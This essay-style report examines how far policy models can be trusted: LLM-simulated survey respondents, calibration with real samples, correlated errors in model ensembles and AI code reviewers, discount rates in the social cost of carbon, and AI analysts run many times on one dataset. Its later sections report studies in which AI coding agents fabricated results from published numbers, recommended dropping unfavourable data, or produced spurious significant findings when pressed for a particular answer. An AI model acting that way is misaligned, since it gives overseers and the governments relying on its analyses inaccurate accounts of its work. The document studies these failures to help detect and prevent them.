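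The same gap affects public health. Report 9 assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine. Suppose 80% of people tell a pollster that they would comply, but only 50% actually do. Even a language-model population that reproduces the poll exactly would overestimate compliance by 30 percentage points. Records of behaviour could help correct this error, so Mao and colleagues sensibly used contact diaries in their French epidemic model. The economic games in the Stanford study also come closer to measuring behaviour than an opinion survey does, but a choice in a short game is poor evidence of whether someone would give up two weeks' pay to stay at home.

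### From one person to a crowd

A simulation can model individuals almost perfectly and still be wrong about the group. In a group of 100 households in the path of a flood, one might leave as soon as the warning comes, another after seeing one household go, another after seeing two go, and so on up to a household that waits for 99. Each departure then triggers the next, and everybody gets out.

Now suppose a simulation gets 99 of the households right, but the one that should follow the first departure waits for two instead. The first household leaves and nobody follows, so the simulation is wrong about what 99 of the 100 households do. Yet if researchers had asked each simulated household how many departures it would wait for, they would have scored the simulation at 99%. If every simulated household instead waited for about 50 others, close to the true average, nobody would leave. The example,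 adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots, is deliberately sensitive to small errors, and most real crowds are less so. But it shows why the Stanford score, which comes from testing people one at a time, can't be applied to a simulated evacuation.

Individual errors can also shrink when agents interact, as they did for one of the four models in Ye and colleagues' cooperation games. Researchers therefore have to test the group's behaviour directly, for example by comparing how many people left, and how quickly, in the simulated evacuation and in a real one.

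Many simulated people do not behave like real ones. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed agent-based models whose agents run on language models. It found that studies often relied on face validity, meaning the behaviour looked realistic to whoever judged it, or on outcomes only loosely tied to the mechanism under study. Before language models arrived, researchers could almost never replicate each other's agent-based models, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may make validation even harder.

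Plausible dialogue is weak evidence that simulated people behave like real ones, because language models learn to produce plausible text whether or not it represents anyone. A reader can judge whether a shopkeeper might complain about a new parking charge, but not whether 20% or 60% of shopkeepers would. The reasons an agent gives for its choices are also weak evidence, because the model generates them the same way and they may not be what led to the choices.

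Another difficulty is that the language model's training data may include studies of the behaviour being simulated. If simulated users of a social network split into hostile camps, the split may result from their interactions, or the model may be reproducing what it learned from published studies of polarisation. Larooij and Törnberg call this a form of data leakage. A researcher testing whether changing the network's rules would reduce polarisation needs the split to result from the interactions, but the transcript would look much the same either way.

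### Two ways to justify using simulated answers

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, compare two strategies for validating simulated answers. The heuristic strategy tests the simulation on some questions with known human answers. If it does well enough, researchers treat simulated and real people as interchangeable on related questions. The other strategy, statistical calibration, always includes some real people who answer the question at hand, and uses them to correct the simulated result. (This differs from calibrating a model's parameters, because it leaves the language model as it is.)

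The heuristic strategy has produced some impressive results. Hullman and colleagues describe two studies that compared simulated and human effect sizes. The correlation was about 0.85 across 70 preregistered survey experiments and about 0.5 across 156 published experiments in psychology and management. In the second study, language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects.

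But in both sets the models overestimated the size of the effects, and in the larger set they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. The 81% means little without this second rate. Suppose a health department has 100 possible messages, of which 20 would change people's behaviour. A simulation with both rates would pick 16 of the 20 that work and 66 of the 80 that don't. Only about a fifth of its picks would work, which is no better than choosing at random. Both rates are the highest reported and vary by model, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects, so a good model could do considerably better.

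Hullman and colleagues argue that the heuristic strategy cannot rule out systematic bias even under optimistic conditions. Good results on 50 old questions don't establish how large the error will be on a new one. Researchers can estimate that error only by asking some real people the new question.

### Correcting a simulation with a small real sample

The basic correction has two parts. A language model generates answers for a large population of $N$ profiles. A random sample of $n$ real people answer the same question, and the model also generates an answer for each of them. With $Y_i$ as a person's real answer and $f(X_i)$ as the simulated answer for the same person, the corrected average is

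$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average over the large simulated population, whose profiles are $\tilde X_j$. The second is the average human-minus-simulated difference.

Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated residents say they would comply with household quarantine. Of 400 real residents, 56% say they would, but the model predicted 68% for the same 400. Its prediction was 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. This is two points above the real sample's 56% because, judging by the model's predictions, the 400 were slightly less willing to comply than the population.

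If the model exaggerates compliance by 12 points everywhere, the exaggeration enters the first term and the second removes it. The model can therefore be badly biased without biasing the estimate. What it has to do is predict which individuals will say yes, because otherwise it adds noise:

| Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 400 real people alone | ±4.9 points |
| Corrected, if the model matches 80% of the individual answers | ±4.3 points |
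| Corrected, if it matches 70% | ±5.3 points |

At 80%, the 400 interviews and the simulation together are about as precise as 510 interviews. That gain is useful but much smaller than a free survey would provide. At 70%, the council would have done better to ignore the simulation. A weighted version of the formula, which multiplies both simulated averages by a number between 0 and 1, largely avoids this problem by giving a poor model less weight. Hullman and colleagues warn that gains may be modest when behaviour is highly variable.

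The correction assumes that the real people are a random sample of the population the profiles describe, or that the researcher can reweight them to match it. It also requires that everybody answer the same question under the same conditions, and that the researcher use the same model and prompt for both sets of profiles. If anyone tunes the model on the answers of the 400, the measured difference will be too small. The correction also treats the human answers as true, so if people overstate their compliance, the corrected figure will also be too high.

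An accurate overall correction may be wrong for particular groups. The 12 points could be an average of zero for homeowners and 24 for renters. The researcher can correct each group separately, but a minority that makes up a tenth of the 400 has only 40 people, and the margin of error from their answers alone is about 15 points. Ratto found lower accuracy for minorities, so the groups that most need correcting may also have the fewest respondents.

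### Can a correction rescue an estimate of a policy's effect?

Real people can only describe, or act under, the conditions they live in. Suppose a council is considering a grant for home insulation. Its simulation has 20% of households insulating without the grant and 60% with it, an effect of 40 points. A survey shows that only 15% insulate at present. If the council corrects for this by subtracting 5 points from both figures, the effect is still 40 points. Correcting a simulation against present behaviour therefore changes the estimated effect only if the error changes with the policy, and the survey can't show whether it does.

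A randomised pilot can correct the simulation's estimate of the grant's effect. The council offers the grant to some randomly chosen households and not to others, then uses the results to correct the simulated insulation rates with and without the grant separately. If 35% of the real households insulate with the grant and 15% without it, the effect is 20 points, half of what the simulation gave. This assumes that the pilot households are typical according to the model, so the corrected figures equal the real ones. The simulation might let the council get the same precision from a smaller pilot, but it could not replace the pilot.

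Hullman and colleagues see heuristic simulation as useful for exploration but unsuitable for confirming an effect, and GovTech Singapore takes the same view of its Echo app. Before a study, simulated people might expose a badly worded question by misunderstanding it, or suggest which of ten designs is most worth testing. A mistake at that stage wastes some effort, but the study with real participants will usually reveal it.

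Part of the case for going further is that the alternatives are imperfect. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a study led by the London School of Economics that surveyed 7,755 people through seven sampling services and compared their answers with those of simulated respondents. The AI results could fall within the range of the seven services. Electric Twin, which sells simulated respondents, supported the study. The services used opt-in panels, online marketplaces and people recruited through social media, none of which is a random sample of the public. The result suggests that a simulation can sometimes compete with a cheap survey, but this can be an easy test because cheap surveys can differ widely from one another.

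The case for using a simulation is stronger when there is no time for a pilot. In March 2020 there was none, so Report 9 relied on a guess that 50% of households would comply with quarantine. A simulation with a correlation of 0.85 to human experiments might well have beaten that guess, and it would have been available the same day. But that correlation comes from survey experiments, and it could be just as high if every simulated effect were twice the real size. The simulated figure would have been most useful as one more value to try in a sensitivity analysis, alongside the 50%, until someone could count how many households were staying at home.

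## What agreement between models shows

A government that cannot test a simulation against real outcomes may instead check whether other models give the same answer. Agreement is good evidence only if the models would probably have made different mistakes.

### Why averages help

Suppose one model forecasts 80 hospital admissions, another forecasts 130, and 110 people are admitted. The average forecast, 105, is closer than either because one model forecast too few admissions and the other too many. If the models had forecast 130 and 140, the average would have been off by 25, the same as the expected error from choosing one at random. Averaging never has a larger error than that expected error, but it can do worse than the best model, which nobody can identify in advance.

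Now suppose the errors of $n$ models each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together). The variance of a sum includes $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, so the average has variance

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, the bracket is 0.525. Two independent models would do about as well, at 0.5, and adding more models with the same correlation would never bring the bracket below that.

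The table applies this to 20 models whose forecasts are each typically off by 100 admissions:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Typical spread between the models | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 71 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 32 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the models agree closely, yet their average is hardly better than a single model. An official who judged the uncertainty by the models' spread would be far too confident. The formula also assumes that each model's errors average out to zero over time. If all the models share a bias, averaging doesn't reduce it.

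### Correlated disease forecasts

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) measured these correlations for models in the American COVID-19 hub. Errors in forecasts of weekly cases had an average correlation of about 0.60. When the researchers sorted the models into four clusters, the correlation within clusters reached 0.91.

They also compared each model's error with that of a forecast that repeats the latest figure. The median model scored 0.87 on this measure, the best model 0.67 and the ensemble 0.66. For 28 models with a correlation of 0.6, the formula predicts that averaging would lower 0.87 to 0.68, close to the ensemble's 0.66. If the errors were independent, averaging would lower it to 0.16. The close match is partly luck, because the correlations come from forecasts of cases and the scores from forecasts of deaths.

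Dudley and Eisenberg blame the habit of tuning each model for its own accuracy, mostly with the same surveillance data. They want hubs to reward models for improving the ensemble, provided the models still beat a naive forecast. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a twenty-first model of the same kind would cut the average's typical error only from 72.5 to 72.4. An independent model with a typical error of 120 would cut it to 62 if given about a quarter of the weight. But correlations change, so a model that helped last winter may not help next winter.

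### Climate models and their relatives

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects results from climate models around the world. Centres join if they have the resources and interest, so nobody designed the collection to cover the range of plausible models. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that research groups share literature, test data, ways of representing physical processes and even code. Some of this sharing is harmless, because all the models should agree where the evidence is strong, as it is for the basic equations of moving fluids. Independence matters for processes that observations have not settled, such as how clouds respond to warming.

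A model with a new name may be a modified copy of an old one. New Zealand's model, for example, shares much of its development with Britain's. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the ancestry of 167 models in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (2022). They cite an estimate that 24 models in the project's third round behaved like about eight independent ones. The formula above gives that result when the average correlation is only 0.09.

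For years, climate researchers usually gave every model equal weight, a practice called "model democracy". The sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6) made this hard to defend. In 18% of its models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the planet by more than 5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). A review of other evidence had put this warming between 2.2°C and 4.9°C with 90% confidence. These "hot models" tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age did poorly there too.

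The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore stopped relying on the simple average for global temperature. It weighted models by how well they matched observed warming, and combined the result with a simple emulator tuned to the other evidence. This reduced projected warming from 2015–2020 to 2100 by 15% to 29%, depending on the scenario. Researchers can get a similar result by dropping every model whose response to a gradual rise in carbon dioxide is outside the IPCC's likely range, but this removes about 40% of the models.

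Another option is to use each model's results at 2°C of warming, whenever it reaches that level. Hot models can then still be included, even though they reach 2°C sooner. However, a city planning a flood barrier also needs to know when the warming will arrive.

### Objections to weighting

A model can match past temperatures because its errors cancel, as in Mitchell's 1970 projection, and its accuracy about today's climate is an unreliable guide to its accuracy about change. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which selecting models on performance alone could produce a worse average than selecting them at random. Giving less weight to related models can too heavily discount a component that a centre may have copied because it was the best available. Giving more weight to models that differ from the rest can give outliers too much influence.

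Dropping the hot models also discards whatever else they represent well. Projections of drought in the American southwest, for instance, vary widely for reasons that have little to do with how much a model warms. The hot models may also turn out to be right. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports on a new way of grading models that favours the ones scientists had rejected. Existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming by that grading, instead of 2.6°C. One new result does not outweigh several lines of evidence, but it shows how much the warming estimate depends on the test used to weight the models.

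Going back to equal votes would give the most influence to whichever family of models had submitted the most versions, which is harder to justify than weighting models by evidence. A government can reasonably use the weighted projection as its best estimate and keep the hot models for planning against unlikely but severe outcomes.

### How British advisers combined their models

From about May 2020, the British government's pandemic modelling committee, SPI-M-O, combined estimates of the reproduction number statistically. It used at least three models, often more than ten, and weighted them equally. Before that, the members settled on a range through discussion.

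According to the UK government's review, combining the outputs of several models lowers the risk from coding errors and biases in individual models. If nine groups estimate the reproduction number at 0.8 and a bug leads a tenth group to estimate 1.8, the average rises only to 0.9, and the odd result gives someone a reason to look for the bug. For the most complex long-range scenarios, the committee tried to learn from the differences between the outputs instead of averaging them.

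Combining models could not correct the flaws they shared. The estimates described transmission two to three weeks earlier, however many models went into them, and the combined short-term projections were especially volatile when a wave was about to turn. In most official models, people varied only by age, so agreement between those models was not evidence against Wood and colleagues' criticism that people vary much more than that. The method was also least available at the start of the pandemic, when the government most needed it, because the smaller groups could not work fast enough.

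### Twenty models from one language model

An AI agent could write 20 epidemic models in the time a university group takes to write one, but their agreement would be weak evidence if they shared the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

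In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary. This was the most common mistake, and it appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

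Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one. Voting did not help when two of the three shared a mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

Ambiguous instructions also caused shared failures. Two people who re-implemented the small city model might interpret its ten-day infectious period differently and so discover that the description is ambiguous, but twenty programs written by one language model might all use the same interpretation, and nobody would notice the ambiguity.

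Language models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

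Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of legal knowledge in which a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right and the best single model got 90.5%.

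These were short questions with known answers, so the correlations may be different for epidemic models. Combining AI-written models can be useful, as it was for Google's ensemble in 2025–26, but those forecasts could soon be checked against admissions figures. There may be no such check when 20 AI-written models all predict that closing schools will work, and their agreement is weak evidence if the assumptions in all of them came from one language model.

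The same problem could affect committees of human experts, because ten university groups that all use the same AI agent may look more independent than they are. A committee could ask each group which language model wrote its code and chose its parameters, much as climate scientists trace the ancestry of their models.

### AI reviewers

Reviewing AI-written code with the language model that wrote it carries a similar risk. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents written by Anthropic's Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 57%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

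Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, show that a different reviewer can do harm. They gave two language models 116 programming problems. A reviewer could rewrite the first program but not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that were correct:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
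| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

After GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, 3 incorrect programs became correct, but 13 correct ones became incorrect. An AI reviewer that only reported suspected faults, leaving someone to test them, would avoid most of this damage. The reviews added 12 to 25 cents to the cost of each problem.

A reviewer's accuracy can matter more than its independence. If two reviewers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the faults, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

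$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same 1% of faults. If their misses had a correlation of 0.36, that share would be 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using reviewers that each miss 7% reduces it to 2.8%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report those two correlations in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested whether pairs of language models would accept the same false statements, inferring each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36 and pairs from different families 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. When the researchers read the internal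 activity another way, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

### What independence costs

Fitting models to different data can reveal errors that having different programmers write them would not. For example, a model fitted to an antibody survey provides a check on one fitted to hospital admissions. But a survey takes money, staff and often weeks of work.

Trying a different theory takes less work. One model might assume that people cut their contacts when officials advise it, and another that they do so as deaths rise. The dispute over Britain's first lockdown left both explanations open. An AI agent can write both versions quickly, but someone should specify the rival theory, because an agent asked only for "another model" may change just the details. Adding a rival theory means estimating more parameters, and may produce a wider range of answers than officials would like.

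A second team may question assumptions that the first takes for granted, especially if the two work separately before comparing results. But additional teams are expensive and scarce, and reaching a consensus takes time. The 1986 experiment shows that people can make the same mistakes even if they never confer, so a second team may repeat the first team's errors.

It also helps if one reviewer starts from the policy question instead of the code. Suppose the council asks whether this winter's restrictions will prevent hospitals from filling up next winter. Before seeing the program, the reviewer lists the mechanisms that matter, including fading immunity, and writes down roughly what answer to expect. The reviewer then finds that the program never moves people from recovered back to susceptible. A reviewer who started with the code might have confirmed that it moved people correctly from susceptible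 to infected to recovered and approved it.

This kind of review repeats part of the modelling, so it could take an expert several days. It also does not replace a search for bugs. An AI reviewer could produce the list in minutes, but if it runs on the same language model that wrote the program, it may leave out the same mechanism.

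## Choices that data cannot settle

Even if a program is free of bugs, fits its data and agrees with every other model, its answer can still depend on how much somebody thinks the future matters. The best-known case is the social cost of carbon, a monetary estimate of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it since 2008 to value regulations that cut emissions.

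### From a tonne of carbon to a sum of money

The estimate comes from an integrated assessment model, which joins a simple model of the climate to a simple model of the economy. The calculation has five steps:

1. Project population, output and emissions, and the warming that follows.
2. Run the model again with slightly more carbon dioxide emitted in one year.
3. Convert the temperatures in both runs into lost output, using a damage function.
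4. Subtract one run from the other to get the extra harm in each future year.
5. Convert each year's harm into its value today, using a discount rate, then add up the results and divide by the extra tonnes.

In DICE, a model built by the American economist William Nordhaus, the share of output left after $T$ degrees of warming is

$$L(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \pi_1 T + \pi_2 T^2}$$

Pindyck (2015) objects in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that no theory or data support this formula, and that a modeller could just as well use $T^3$. Suppose $\pi_1$ is zero and both versions give a 1% loss of output at 2°C. At 5°C, the original formula gives a 6% loss and the $T^3$ version gives 14%. No modern economy has been through 5°C of warming, so nobody can check which estimate is closer.

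Research can still improve parts of the damage estimate. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, 2026) allowed for some seasons warming more than others, which raised the estimated mid-century damage to growth by about 16%. The damage function concerns facts that nobody yet knows, but choosing a discount rate also involves a judgement that no fact would settle.

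### What the future is worth

At a discount rate $r$, harm that occurs in $t$ years is divided by $(1 + r)^t$. Harm of $1,000 in 100 years is therefore valued today at $138 at a rate of 2%, $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%. A government using 7% would spend at most $1.15 now to prevent that harm.

Economists often build the rate from three numbers:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $g$ is the forecast growth of income per person. $\eta$ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1, an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. $\delta$ is a discount on people's welfare simply because they live later.

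Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set $\eta$ at 1 and $\delta$ at 0.1%. The 0.1% allowed for a small chance that humanity dies out, which Stern considered the only reason to count people's welfare for less because of when they were born. Nordhaus set $\eta$ at 2 and $\delta$ at 1.5% in his 2008 analysis so that the resulting discount rate would match the returns people earn on investments. He argued that if other investments pay better than cutting emissions, a society can do more for its descendants by making those investments.

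If incomes grow 1.3% a year, as Stern assumed, Stern's choices give a discount rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus's give 4.1%. The $1,000 of harm is then worth $249 today at Stern's rate and $18 at Nordhaus's. Stern called for deep emissions cuts at once, while Nordhaus called for a carbon price that starts low and rises.

Both positions have a weak point. Market returns reflect transactions among people alive today, and the profits from other investments may not reach the people whom climate change harms. Stern's values, applied consistently, would require people today to save a very large share of their income for descendants who will probably be richer. Measuring market returns can't settle whether they are the right standard for harm to people not yet born.

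### The official American values

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces how the official figure changed with the government:

| Estimate | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Obama | $50 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2019, Trump | $1 to $8 (2016 dollars) | 7% and 3% | United States only |
| 2021, Biden | $89 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
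| 2023, Biden | $140 to $380 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide |

The rows are not strictly comparable, but some of the changes have clear causes. The 2019 estimates came from models similar to the earlier ones, so the fall was mainly due to higher discount rates and the decision to ignore harm abroad. The two Biden estimates are both in dollars of the same year and for emissions in 2030. At a discount rate of 2.5%, newer research and methods raised the value from $89 to $140, and lowering the rate to 1.5% raised it to $380.

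The federal government now has no official value for the social cost of carbon. In May 2025 Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would need to put a price on emissions in few cases or none. Even where the courts require an agency to count emissions, he wrote, it should not convert them into dollars, because the uncertainties, including the discount rate, are too great. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reports that a month later the Environmental Protection Agency proposed scrapping carbon limits for power plants, with an analysis that put no money value on the climate damage. The measure survives in some states. Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reports that the new energy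 plan from Virginia's governor refers to it.

If an analysis gives the costs of a rule in dollars but leaves out the climate damage, that damage counts as zero in the total, so leaving it out is still a judgement about its value.

### A false look of precision

Pindyck calls integrated assessment models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He argues that modellers have so much freedom in choosing the inputs that they can get almost any result they want and present an opinion as science. He doesn't think drawing the inputs from probability distributions would help, because nobody knows the right distributions. In earlier work, he tried three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and the amount people should pay to prevent warming differed greatly among them.

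Pindyck expects the models' defenders to reply that every model simplifies, and that climate policy involves too many interacting parts to think through without one. He also expects them to argue that an expert who offers a figure is relying on some unstated model anyway, so it is better to write the model down. He accepts that the models are useful for teaching how the parts fit together, but for policy he would rather rely on expert opinion, perhaps with the help of simple, transparent models.

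The reply about experts is a good one, because someone who says that a tonne does $100 of harm has also chosen a discount rate, and nobody can see what it is. Pindyck's charge is convincing against a single published figure, but much less so against a table that puts $140 next to $380 with the reason for the difference. Uncertainty alone doesn't determine the policy. Clark cites it as a reason to leave climate damage out of the calculations, while Pindyck thinks the chance of a catastrophe should be the main argument for strict limits on emissions.

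### What an agent decides unasked

Suppose a council asks an AI agent whether a flood barrier is worth building. The barrier costs $35 million now and would prevent $1 million of damage a year for 100 years. The request doesn't mention a discount rate, so the agent has to supply one:

| Discount rate | Value today of the damage prevented | Worth $35 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $43.1 million | Yes |
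| 3% | $31.6 million | No |
| 7% | $14.3 million | No |

The agent might choose 3% because that rate is common in its training data. Its code would be correct, and the council might never learn that the answer depended on the rate. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) warns that language models' answers to open questions generally contain such hidden decisions about how to frame the question, what to assume and what to value. Agents fill gaps about facts in the same way. For example, agents using Epydemix had to guess what "rapid" vaccination meant.

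### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Several teams have measured how much such choices matter by giving many AI agents the same data and the same question. The idea comes from studies of human researchers. In one, 29 research teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American share fund. The middle half of the agents' estimates of the change in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that used the same measure, the spread was no more than a quarter of a percentage point. Neither measure is wrong, but a reader of one report would not know that the other measure gave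 a different answer. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a great deal, but largely because the agents copied those reports.

The wording of a request can also change the conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run about 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the one on red cards. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results, and the rest still reached different conclusions. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents urged to search for support found it more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses by agents urged to find support,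 which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The table shows how many of 20 runs concluded that it does:

| Agent | Neutral request | Told to believe that it does | Told to select results that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
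| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Claude Code's estimates hardly changed between the first column and the last, but the way it turned them into a verdict did. Under the last request, 12 of its 20 plans had no rule for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended with the verdict that it did.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that assigning AI agents a belief was enough to change their estimates. They gave agents opposite views on immigration and told all of them to analyse similar data rigorously. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration could have no effect. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the agents' analyses passed an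 AI review, and 31 of a sample of 40 were passed by a majority of the expert reviewers.

The two studies differ in ways that may explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs and had each agent pick one result out of 100, which gives a belief more chances to influence the answer. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, and averaged all the estimates in each run. The two studies also used different language models. A government should expect that asking an agent for a particular answer will affect its conclusion, and can't rule out that a hint would too.

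Pressure to confirm a result can also lead agents to fabricate results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents had correctly judged that they could not complete an analysis. When the researchers asked them to confirm the published findings instead, the agents made up results using numbers from the published paper.

### Showing one run out of many

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. If two variables were unrelated, a single comparison would show a pattern at least that strong 1.9% of the time. But ten variables make 45 pairs. If none were related, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of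 at least one result that strong would be 58%.

In general, if each version of an analysis has a 5% chance of showing an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent versions shows it is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If a policy has no effect, the chance of finding at least one effect significant at the 5% level is 23% with five independent versions of an analysis, 64% with 20 and over 99% with 100. Versions that share the same data are not independent, so the true chance is usually lower, but it still rises with each version tried. Policy simulations have the same problem even without p-values. If a policy fails under nine out of ten defensible combinations of settings, someone who tries 22 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one in which it succeeds.

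People could always search like this, but it took weeks. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent fitted 100 versions of a model in about 15 minutes, for $1.68. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes employees who asked an agent to find a valid reason for dropping a date that spoiled their result. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing unfavourable days.

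This can happen without anyone intending it. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a test chosen in advance would have produced one 5% of the time.

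### Writing the choices down first

It is easiest to list the contested choices before anyone has seen a result. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published studies. One agent lists the choices, a second rejects the invalid options, a third runs all the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks its work. They tried it on ten papers, for tens of dollars each. The direction of the published effects mostly held up, but their statistical significance often did not. A fixed list can miss some choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that in the study by Bertran and colleagues, about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from the agents' work did not fit the researchers' categories. A reviewing agent also can't settle a question of values. It could reject a discount rate of 40% for the flood barrier, but the choice between 2% and 3% belongs to the council.

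Next, the council can set the plan before the agent runs anything. The plan should include the rule for reaching a verdict from the numbers, since that rule was missing when Claude Code changed its conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues note that a complete plan removes the problem of selection but also gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. A plan is also easy to fake, because someone could run the analysis privately and then write a plan that leads to the answer they liked. It is more credible if someone else has a copy before the agent receives the data.

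Logging every run makes it possible to see how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which is twice the share of defensible analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. If only 2 of 100 logged runs show a benefit at least as large as the one in a minister's speech, the m-value is 0.04. The m-value depends on which agents produced the runs and how their instructions described the task, though two agents gave very similar m-values for the immigration question.

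Gunsilius and colleagues instead rerun the agent on random parts of the data to see whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks good. If it picks that analysis 2.4 times as often in those cases as it does overall, the p-value is multiplied by 2.4, so 0.02 becomes 0.048. This corrects for the agent's choices but not for those of a person who keeps rewording the request, so the record should also include the requests. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the requests with the code and data.

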